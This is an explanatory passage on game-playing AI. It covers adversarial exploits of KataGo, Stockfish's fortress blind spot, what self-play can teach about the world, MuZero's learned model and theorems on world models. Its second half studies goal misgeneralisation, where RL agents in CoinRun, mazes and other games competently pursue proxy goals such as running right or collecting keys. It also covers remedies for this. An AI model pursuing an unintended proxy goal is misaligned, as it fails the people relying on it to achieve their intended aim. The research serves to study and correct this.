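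In August 2026 KataGo began switching its self-play to transformer networks, which the project describes as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. Its current training run has passed 106 million games. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against cyclic attacks, but the result with the vision transformer suggests that changing the architecture alone is unlikely to have fixed the weakness.

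Similar weaknesses appear in other games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) describes card-playing agents that were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The researchers credit search for the difference, though they ran the test only once for each agent. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested an agent trained through self-play on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. It scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a partner trained to find its weaknesses. The partner exploited the agent's reliance on the two cooks always moving around each other clockwise, rather than simply sabotaging the game.

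### Fortresses

Even with no attacker involved, chess engines misjudge some positions that people find easy, such as fortresses. The blog post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra pieces but cannot make progress, while Black can safely move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. A person can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

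According to the post, Leela does no better on such positions, but the larger of Monroe and Chalmers's networks did recognise one.

A commenter on the post explains why Stockfish's developers have not made handling fortresses a priority. They test every change in a series of self-play games and reject it if it makes the engine weaker. Fortresses are rare, and past attempts to detect them have not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thinks it would be fairly easy to build a version that handles fortresses but is slightly weaker overall. The developers have little competitive reason to make that trade, since Stockfish already keeps winning engine championships.

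### Why rare faults survive

KataGo's blind spot and Stockfish's trouble with fortresses have much the same explanation. In both training and testing, the pressure to fix a fault is roughly proportional to how often it arises and how much it affects results, so serious faults that rarely arise can persist.

Suppose a program has two faults. The first arises in one self-play game in ten and loses 0.1 points each time, an average loss of 0.01 points per game. The second arises in one game in 100,000 and loses a whole point, an average loss of 0.00001 points per game. Against an equal opponent, fixing the first would gain about 7 Elo points, and fixing the second less than 0.01. Training on self-play games therefore gives a thousand times more weight to fixing the first, even though an opponent that can bring about the second in every game will win every game.

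Networks tend to learn common positions first, so a program can gain hundreds of rating points while a rare fault remains. Self-play may make the problem worse because both sides have the same fault. If neither side evaluates a ring of stones as weak, the ring may survive to the end of the game, leaving the program with no evidence that the ring was in danger.

A rare fault could still disappear if the network applied what it had learned from common positions. Wu says this does not happen enough with cyclic groups. They vary in size, contents, number of adjacent empty points and many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them.

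According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the attacks might show that KataGo has almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that retraining could remove, or that it has a huge number of errors, with a new exploit available after every repair. Wu's account and the nine rounds of retraining fit the second possibility better, at least for cyclic groups. But the repairs increase the compute that attacks need, and Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work.

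### Network size, search and data

Nobody has tested the effect of network size alone. Ruoss and colleagues tried Chess960 only with their smallest network, and Mészáros and colleagues trained only one size. KataGo's networks became much stronger without losing the weakness, but their design and training data changed too. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness.

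More search helps, but how much depends on the fault. The gift attack relies on a mistake only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it fairly easily. One attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained against the final version of KataGo from the nine rounds won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Against the original cyclic attack, increasing the search from 4,096 positions per move to 10 million reduced the attacker's win rate only from 97 to 72 per cent.

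The network guides the search, which limits how well search can correct the network's mistakes. If the policy gives the saving move a very low probability, the search rarely tries it. If the value estimate is above 99 per cent in every line, there is also little reason to look for an alternative. According to a reply in a 2021 forum thread, *a rare katago l&d issue*, search has a surprisingly limited ability to fix a network's wrong judgement, whereas people adjust their judgement during a game as they read out the moves. The weights that produced KataGo's mistake stay the same throughout the game.

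The clearest evidence on varied data comes from Ruoss and colleagues, who trained two networks of the same 9-million-parameter design on the same million games. One network saw each distinct position equally often, while the other saw positions as often as they occurred in the games, so common openings were repeated many times. The first solved 83.3 per cent of puzzles and the second 49.9 per cent. The first also matched Stockfish's best move more often (63.0 against 48.2 per cent), although that test used each position only once, which favours a network trained the same way.

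Varied data also helped with larger Go boards. KataGo's networks accept boards of different sizes, but the official ones start to play nonsensically when the sides reach 30 or more points. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, a volunteer spent months training one of them further on large boards, and it now beats the official networks on those boards almost every time. Both can run in the same program, so the improvement came from the extra training, not from new rules or a new search method.

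Adding data for cyclic groups is harder, because someone first has to find the positions where the program fails. In the nine rounds of retraining, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

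## Why training on a game limits what can be learned about anything else

Training on more varied games can correct some of a program's mistakes about Go. But because of how training works, a network of any size can learn about the world outside Go only if that world affects the games in some way.

### Two worlds with the same games

Suppose a chess program trains by self-play on a sealed computer and never plays against a human. The world outside the computer is either world A, where human players tire during long games and make more mistakes, or world B, where they never tire.

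Let P_A(D) be the probability that training in world A produces a particular set of games D, and let ℓ(θ, D) be the loss on those games of a network with weights θ. The expected loss in world A is

L_A(θ) = Σ P_A(D) ℓ(θ, D)

where the sum runs over every possible set of games. World B has the same formula with P_B in place of P_A. If P_A(D) = P_B(D) for every D, all the terms match, and L_A(θ) = L_B(θ) for every θ. A network that somehow represented humans as tiring would have the same expected loss in world B, where this is false, as in world A, where it is true. Training therefore cannot favour the network that is right.

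In self-play the network generates its own training games, but the probabilities of those games are the same in both worlds. Training starts from random weights, chosen by the same method in each world. Those weights and the rules fix the probabilities of the first games. The first games determine the first update, and the updated network plays the next games, so the probabilities match at every step. Someone who examined every weight of the finished network would therefore learn nothing about which world it came from.

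The network could still end up biased towards one world, perhaps because of its design or the weight penalty. But it would have the same bias in the other world, so it would be right only by luck.

An ideal reasoner would do no better. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two worlds after seeing the games:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P_A(D) / P_B(D)]

The last factor is 1, so the odds stay where they started.

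The argument applies only to worlds that produce the same games. If people in another world played chess by different rules, the program's games would differ too, and the network could learn those rules. The network can therefore use the games to rule out some worlds, but not to tell apart worlds that would all have produced the same games.

### What a leak makes learnable

Now suppose that the network instead learns to predict moves in recorded human games. After move 60, players blunder in 8 per cent of positions in world A and 4 per cent in world B. If the true rate is p and the network predicts a blunder with probability q, its expected loss per position is

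−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

| Predicted blunder rate | Loss in world A | Loss in world B |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.279 | 0.181 |
| 4% | 0.295 | 0.168 |

In each world the correct prediction now has the lower loss, so training pushes the network towards it. In world A the losses differ by only about 0.016 per position, but after 1,000 independent positions the evidence would typically favour world A by about 12 million to one.

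The network can still learn only a narrow range of facts from this leak. In a hypothetical world C, players never tire but run short of time late in the game, and they also blunder in 8 per cent of positions. The network cannot tell A from C unless the records differ in some other way, for example by including the time spent on each move.

Training on a game can teach a program something about the people who play it. Karvonen's chess networks, for example, learned to represent players' skill from the moves alone. A program trained against people could also learn to predict their mistakes, because doing so could help it win more often.

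### How much could a powerful reasoner infer?

One objection is that a powerful enough reasoner could learn a great deal from a very small leak of information. Yudkowsky (2008) argues this in *That Alien Message*, a story about a humanity whose average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit per second. After about six weeks, people have received some 4 million bits, which form a picture. From this and a few later pictures, they work out much of the physics of the universe that is simulating theirs. They eventually learn enough about its inhabitants to trick them.

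Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

He accepts that one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that it carries no information about anything that has exactly zero correlation with it. But he points out that even the slightest correlation provides some information.

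In a 2023 reply, the blogger and computational physicist titotal agrees that the first few frames would rule out an enormous number of possible worlds. After that, each frame adds less, and infinitely many worlds still fit the frames. The apple might be falling because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, or because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Measuring such a force took an experiment with heavy balls, shielded from wind and vibration.

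The reply also includes pictures of an apple and some grass, and invites readers to think about how a superintelligence might deduce general relativity from them. It later says that both are computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's law of gravity.

Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than the one titotal mainly attacks, since considering a hypothesis is not the same as believing it. But titotal is right that intelligence cannot replace a missing observation. Yudkowsky and titotal also agree about the case of zero correlation, and the two-worlds argument depends only on that case.

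Self-play chess reveals much less about the outside world than webcam video does. Gravity affects how an apple moves across the screen, but not which chess moves are legal or good. The best clue chess gives about the outside world is probably its rules. A reasoner who already knew something about how intelligent creatures evolve might guess from them that the inventors of chess liked to compete in pairs. A network that starts from random weights lacks this knowledge and would have to acquire it in training.

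### What the loss rewards

Information in the training data may therefore have no effect on what a network learns. Training rewards a network for using a fact only if the fact improves its predictions. Let s be the network's input, t the target it has to predict, and W the outside world. If

P(t | s, W) = P(t | s)

then someone who already knows s gains nothing by also knowing W. This is true of AlphaZero, whose targets are the search's move proportions and the result of the game. Even if the rules of chess hold clues about the people who invented them, working out those clues would not help the network predict either target.

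Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on positions from human games to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances. The positions contain plenty of information about which openings people like and which mistakes they make, but Stockfish's estimate does not depend on who reached the position, so training did not reward the networks for learning about people. Human habits affected the weights only indirectly, by making some positions more common than others.

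A larger network can learn fainter traces of the outside world from game data, because it has more capacity left for patterns that reduce the loss only slightly. A network a million times larger might detect much subtler signs of fatigue in human games, but self-play games contain no such signs.

### MuZero's model of the game

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own substitute for the rules. MuZero is a good test of what information a network keeps when training doesn't specify what to keep.

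1. A representation function h turns the observations so far, such as board positions or screen images, into a set of numbers called the hidden state, s⁰.
2. A dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: (r¹, s¹) = g(s⁰, a¹). Applying g again gives s², and so on.
3. A prediction function f gives a policy and a value estimate for each hidden state: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).
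4. A tree search like AlphaZero's explores possible futures, using g to step from one to the next.
5. In training, the program takes a stretch of a game it has played, feeds the actions into g for K = 5 steps, and compares its predictions with what happened.

The loss adds up the errors over these steps:

l = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

Here uₖ is the actual reward, zₖ is the final result in board games or a total based on later rewards in Atari, and πₖ contains the search's move proportions. The three error terms cover reward, value and policy. None of them compares the hidden state with the real board, so the network can represent the game in any way that makes these predictions accurate.

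MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It set a record for average performance across 57 Atari games. In Go, its model supported searches of up to 10 seconds per move, although training used searches of about a tenth of a second.

A model like this can ignore part of the environment without making the agent play any worse. Suppose an agent walks along a corridor and gets a reward at the far end, while a lamp on the wall changes colour at every step. A model that always predicts a green lamp still gives the correct value for any way of walking that ignores the lamp. If a new task rewards the agent for arriving when the lamp is red, the model can't help it time its arrival, even though the agent has seen the lamp thousands of times.

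Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) make this precise in *Proper Value Equivalence*. A policy's value is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards usually counting for less. A model is "properly" value equivalent if it gives the same values as the real environment for every policy in a chosen set. They prove that such a model can assign any behaviour to features that do not affect those values. If the set contains every policy, the best plan according to the model is also best in the real environment. They also show that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss pushes its model towards value equivalence.

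### How accurate the model is in practice

MuZero's model does not fully achieve even this limited kind of accuracy. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained agents on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The model was very accurate over one or two steps, but its errors grew the further ahead it predicted, even when the agent followed its usual policy.

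The errors were also larger for actions that the agent rarely took. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. Such a model does little to help an agent find a better way to play.

MuZero's policy partly hides the problem by steering the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. When He and colleagues removed that guidance and had the search try actions without favouring any in advance, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. (They had also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, to test the model on its own.)

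Board games seem easier to model. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder to reconstruct the board or screen from MuZero's hidden state. In 9 × 9 Go and in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the reconstructed boards stayed accurate for a few steps and then gradually blurred. Errors generally grew more slowly than in three Atari games. They were larger in positions typical of early training, which the finished agents no longer reached. Search could compensate for many errors, though very large searches could make play worse.

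Guei and colleagues trained the networks to make these reconstructions, so their results do not show how much information about the board an ordinary MuZero network would keep. The decoder made little difference to playing strength in the board games, as we would expect if training on reward, value and policy already teaches the network most of what it needs for planning.

Later agents that plan with learned models can also succeed at a task with inaccurate models. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three designs on simple tasks such as balancing a pole. They had each model predict many steps ahead and compared the predicted hidden states with those the agent computed from what actually happened. Some agents that did well at their task had very inaccurate models. For one design, TD-MPC2, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the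 parts that predict reward, value and policy, and planned using only the model of how the hidden state changes. Agents with accurate models did as well as before, but agents that had learned from pixels to swing up a pendulum or a pole did much worse. This suggests that the removed parts had been compensating for a poor model.

### When an agent must have a world model

An agent trained for one goal can leave out much of what there is to learn about its environment, but it can leave out far less if it must achieve many goals. This idea underlies the theorem in *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

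The theorem assumes an environment with at least two actions and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. Actions can have random effects, but the probabilities of those effects never change. The agent can see the full state, takes a goal as part of its input, and does not choose its actions at random. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence.

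Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible one. For the theorem, an agent has regret of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent)

If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

The proof shows how to extract a model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot slips 30 per cent of the time when it steps forward from an icy square, and a researcher wants to recover that figure.

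1. The researcher gives the robot a goal with two options. It must step forward from the square ten times, returning after each attempt, and slip either at most r times or more than r times.
2. Each option requires a different first action, so the robot's first action reveals which one it is pursuing.
3. The researcher repeats this for different values of r and notes where the robot's choice switches.

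| r | Chance of at most r slips | Chance of more than r slips | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than 2 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most 3 |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most 4 |

A perfect agent switches at r = 3, from which the researcher can infer that the chance of slipping is between about 26 and 36 per cent. More attempts would narrow the range. The estimate is less precise for an agent with higher regret. If δ is 0.4, the agent needs only a 37 per cent chance of success when r is 2. Either option meets that requirement, so the agent might switch one step early.

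Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces a complete model of the environment. If P is the true probability of an outcome and P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the error is at most 0.07, and raising n to 10,000 lowers that limit to 0.007. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, n = 100 allows an error nearly five times as large as the probability, so a capable agent might have learned nothing about it.

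Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still had low average error.

A second theorem covers agents whose goals extend only to the next step. Such an agent can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, so it does not need a world model.

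*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state of their environment. For this extension, δ must be below one half, because otherwise an agent could meet the standard by tossing a coin between the two options. The paper also shows that, for agents that don't act at random, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough to recover the model.

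In the extension to hidden states, the goals still refer to the real state, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Because there is no time limit, the agent can even act at random after its first action and still be optimal. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if agents were penalised for taking too long. If the goals instead refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

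### One goal and one environment

AlphaZero does not take a goal as input, so nobody can offer it these choices. The policy of an agent with only one goal may reveal very little. An agent that always wants to reach the right-hand end of a corridor can keep walking right, and we can't learn from its choices what would happen if it walked left. The theorem does not rule out a world model in such an agent. The Sokoban agent had only one task and still learned to represent where its pushes would move the boxes, just as Othello-GPT learned to represent the board. Researchers had to find those representations by experiment, because no theorem guaranteed them.

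The guarantee also covers only the environment in which the agent can achieve its goals. A chess agent that met the theorem's assumptions and could follow almost any instruction about the board, such as trading queens before move 20 or promoting a pawn to a knight, would have to encode how each move changes the position and how its opponent tends to reply. A single game of chess does not meet those assumptions, because captured pieces never return, but a series of games could. If the opponent were another program, the probabilities of its replies would be the same whether or not humans tire, and so would the agent's model. If the opponents were people, the agent would have to learn that they blunder more often late in the game, but not why.

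## Which goals trained agents pursue in new environments

AlphaZero takes no instructions and has one aim, to win. That aim comes partly from training and partly from the code around the network. The source of the aim affects how the program would behave if the aim changed and what could carry over to a new environment.

### Where the aim of winning sits

AlphaZero pursues wins because its search selects moves that lead to positions with a high estimated value, and that estimate is trained on game results. Suppose the search has examined three moves for White: a rook move leading to a position valued at 0.1, a knight sacrifice leading to one valued at 0.6, and a pawn push that loses the queen and leads to one valued at −0.8. White plays the knight sacrifice because it leads to the position with the highest value.

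Now a programmer reverses the sign of every value in the search, including the results of finished games. The three values become −0.1, −0.6 and 0.8, so White pushes the pawn and loses the queen. The network's weights and everything it represents about chess stay the same.

The altered program would be clumsy at losing and would probably need retraining to do it skilfully. Its search would model the opponent as also trying to lose, because the reversal applies to both sides' turns. Its value estimates would still predict results between players who are trying to win, and its policy would still steer the search towards moves that help to win.

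Reversing the value estimate v has no effect on a program that plays directly from the policy p, because the network computes p and v side by side from the position. Making the program pick the least likely move is not the same as making it try to lose, since p may give a pointless rook move and a queen blunder the same probability of 0.001, even though the blunder is worse. In a network that imitates human games, winning may be only a pattern in the moves that people choose.

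Switching the goal does not require search, however. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained estimates the winning chances after each legal move, and a programmer could make it play to lose by having it pick the move with the lowest estimate. The switch depends on whether the program chooses its moves by comparing predicted outcomes.

A trained agent's policy can depart from its own value estimate. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Training used a value estimate to improve the policy, but the finished agent acted from the policy alone. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the value estimate was highest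 just before it, so an agent that followed the estimate would have stopped there. Instead, the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Its policy was closer to "keep moving right" than to "go to the wall", and neither was the intended goal of getting the coin.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in a new environment. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new environment, by which it means that the agent could quickly learn to do the task well. The paper's definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally.

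An example from Shah and colleagues shows how pursuing the wrong goal differs from losing competence. An agent in a 3D environment earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changed each episode. During training, a partner program often visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead paired it with a partner that always used a wrong order, it skilfully followed the partner past obstacles and was penalised repeatedly. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its input included the penalties.

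Langosco and colleagues also propose a numerical test. They compare how likely an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how likely it would be if it were following a fixed rule for reacting to the square ahead. On a grid, the test gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that a path leading efficiently to the wrong square was goal-directed, and about 7 per cent for a path that mostly wandered. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

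### Rewards that training cannot tell apart

Let R₁ be a reward for touching the coin and R₂ a reward of the same size for reaching the right-hand end of the level. The value of a policy π under reward R is

V_R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action, γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards, and E is the average over the training levels. If the coin is always at the end, R₁ and R₂ are equal at every step that can occur in training. All the terms in the two sums match, so V_R₁(π) = V_R₂(π) for every policy.

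If two rewards are identical throughout training, training runs the same way under either, so no one could tell from the trained network, however large, which one the programmer intended. The goal the network appears to pursue in a new level depends on what its design and training method make easiest to learn, and partly on chance.

The same ambiguity exists in chess, where a reward for winning and a reward for winning only on a 64-square board have the same value in every ordinary game.

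An agent can learn to pursue a proxy, an unintended goal that usually calls for the same behaviour as the true goal, even if some training levels separate the two. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers training in which only a fraction α of levels do so. If the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If α is 0.01 and training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average score, the agent can ignore the true goal completely. It may then earn almost no reward in a new environment where every level separates the two goals. The theorem shows that training can end with such an agent, but not how often it will.

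### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, then tested the agents on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and ran to the end, but they generally ignored the coin.

The agents sometimes hit the coin on the way, which makes it hard to tell whether it attracted them. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident, and found that their agents hit the visible coin somewhat more often. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. In a third version, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a trained *CoinRun* agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a program that just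 kept moving right. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters could account for that gap, so the coin seems to have had little or no effect on where the agents went.

Langosco and colleagues then varied how often the coin was in a random place during training. Placing it randomly in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and doing so more often reduced it further. In Shah and colleagues' version, placing the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of each training level was enough for agents to find it anywhere in new levels. The original 100,000 levels varied in many ways, but the coin was always at the end.

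An experiment with mazes had a similar result. Agents trained with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, and made the region larger in successive experiments. As the region grew, the agents performed better with the cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. By then, heading for the corner was already an imperfect strategy in training.

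In another maze, the reward was a yellow line, and the test offered a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. This counts as misgeneralisation if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, but the training reward did not distinguish between them. Chance can also affect which feature an agent pursues. The blog post *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully capable.

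Langosco and colleagues' third game rewards an agent only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the test instead had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it held. Collecting keys had been an instrumental goal, useful only for opening chests, but the agent kept pursuing it when extra keys no longer helped. A likely reason is that keys come up more often than rewards, which makes collecting them easier to learn.

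In two of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent's own success can change its environment. In one, the agent collects apples, avoids monsters and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. Agents trained in 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained in 200-step episodes. The short episodes contained evidence of the right goal, since apples earned reward and shields never did, but preferring shields reduced reward too little for training to correct the preference.

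In the other game, an agent that never stops learning earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

### Predicting the goal from the training

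If training does not determine which goal an agent learns, the agent's design and history may still make some goals much more likely than others. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether they could predict which goals agents would pursue. They trained twelve agents to reach one object each in small random mazes. The objects were black, red or blue crosses, diamonds, pluses or rings. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which produced 96 more agents.

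Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first. Adding one new colour and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, which made 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

The agents had fairly consistent preferences among these objects, even though training had never required them to choose between most of them. Brown and Young gave each object an Elo rating for each agent, treating the agent's choices like the results of chess games between the objects. Ratings fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the rest, excluding near-ties.

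Several regularities accounted for those preferences.

- Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent that had trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one that had trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.
- Early goals persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds.
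- A feature that appeared in both stages became stronger and held back the learning of new ones. After training on a red diamond, an agent that moved on to a red cross learned to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross.
- When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences considerably. When they shared none, order had no strong effect.

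Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model. An object's value V is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and the agent reaches the object, instead of running out of time, with probability e^V / (1 + e^V). Training raises the goal object's value to a target T. Ignoring interactions between features, each of its features gains

dᵢ / (Σⱼ dⱼ) × (T − V)

where dᵢ is how readily the network learns to value feature i, and the sum covers the goal's colour and shape. Their fitted values of d are about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 8.9 for crosses, and T is about 1.4, which corresponds to reaching the object 80 per cent of the time. If all features start at zero, the simplified model gives these values.

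| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.41 |

In the second row, the agent already values red at 0.79 when the second stage begins, so it is more than halfway to the target before it has learned anything about crosses. Some of the real agents showed no drop in reward when their goal changed, because the new object shared a feature that they already pursued.

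The full model includes interactions between features and has 57 fitted parameters, shared across all agents. Brown and Young applied it to 298 agents, including 190 that trained with a distracting object in at least one stage. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of clear cases, or 79.03 per cent when they excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. These figures come from the data used to fit the model, but its error hardly rose on held-out training histories. A version fitted only to single-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents much better than chance.

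A version that considered only the last stage of training scored 77.28 per cent, so the earlier history matters. Ignoring the order of the stages still gave 87.10 per cent, so order adds little on average. All the agents used the same 4.8-million-parameter design, and Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history. The importance of shape probably comes from the convolutional design. The results show that goals can be predictable in a small, controlled setting where a goal is a colour and a shape.

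### Attempts to correct the goal

More varied training is the most direct remedy, but the amount needed depends on the game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the proportion of training levels in which pursuing the proxy did not achieve the true goal. With ordinary training, these levels had to make up about 10 per cent of the total when the proxy was reaching a corner of the maze or collecting keys instead of opening chests, but 1 per cent was enough when it was reaching a dish that usually held the cheese.

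They also tested a program that finds useful levels automatically by selecting those where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible reward, is high. If the agent runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese elsewhere have high regret, so they appear more often in training. In theory, an agent that comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels.

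All versions of this method worked in the corner maze when 1 per cent of the original levels separated the goals. The strongest version worked in all three games at every proportion tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000. However, it relied on calculating the best possible reward exactly, which is rarely possible. When the same method had to estimate that reward from the agent's own experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The agent rarely opened many chests by chance in the levels that separated the goals, so the program underestimated how much better the agent could do. Every version also needs the reward to be correct in those levels, which a designer may not have thought about.

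Armstrong and colleagues tested an agent that considers several possible rewards. The agent collected images from 50 CoinRun levels in which the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward. A proprietary algorithm compared these images with the training levels and produced two possible rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. The agent could pursue the average of the two, or a person could look at an example of each and choose. The agent then trained further in the new levels, using its own estimate of the reward.

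| CoinRun player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent pursuing both possible rewards | 65.42% |
| Agent after a person chose the reward | 71.70% |

One human choice made a large difference, though the agent also had more practice in the new levels than the standard agent did.

An agent could ask for help when it is uncertain. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert, a second agent trained with the coin in random places. Asking for help improved the results. But when the agent asked because it was uncertain about its next action, it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and this worked less well than asking at random times. Asking when the screen or the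 agent's internal activations were unusual did no better than asking at random.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs in the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. The one given the screen image asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other, given only the agent's internal activations, asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1 per cent) than when it was not (13.4 per cent). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The agent's activations therefore do not seem to represent the coin. Training did not require them to, because reaching the end of the level always brought the reward. This limits any remedy that relies on the agent to detect that its goal is ambiguous.

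A language model can detect that an agent's training leaves its goal ambiguous. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the cheese maze and samples of an agent's behaviour. In 80 per cent of queries, the model identified that training did not separate the cheese from its location. Nait El Barj and Sautory then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 Turbo compare pairs of attempts, and trained a new reward on its judgements. The agent finished training with this new reward, but in the original kind of maze.

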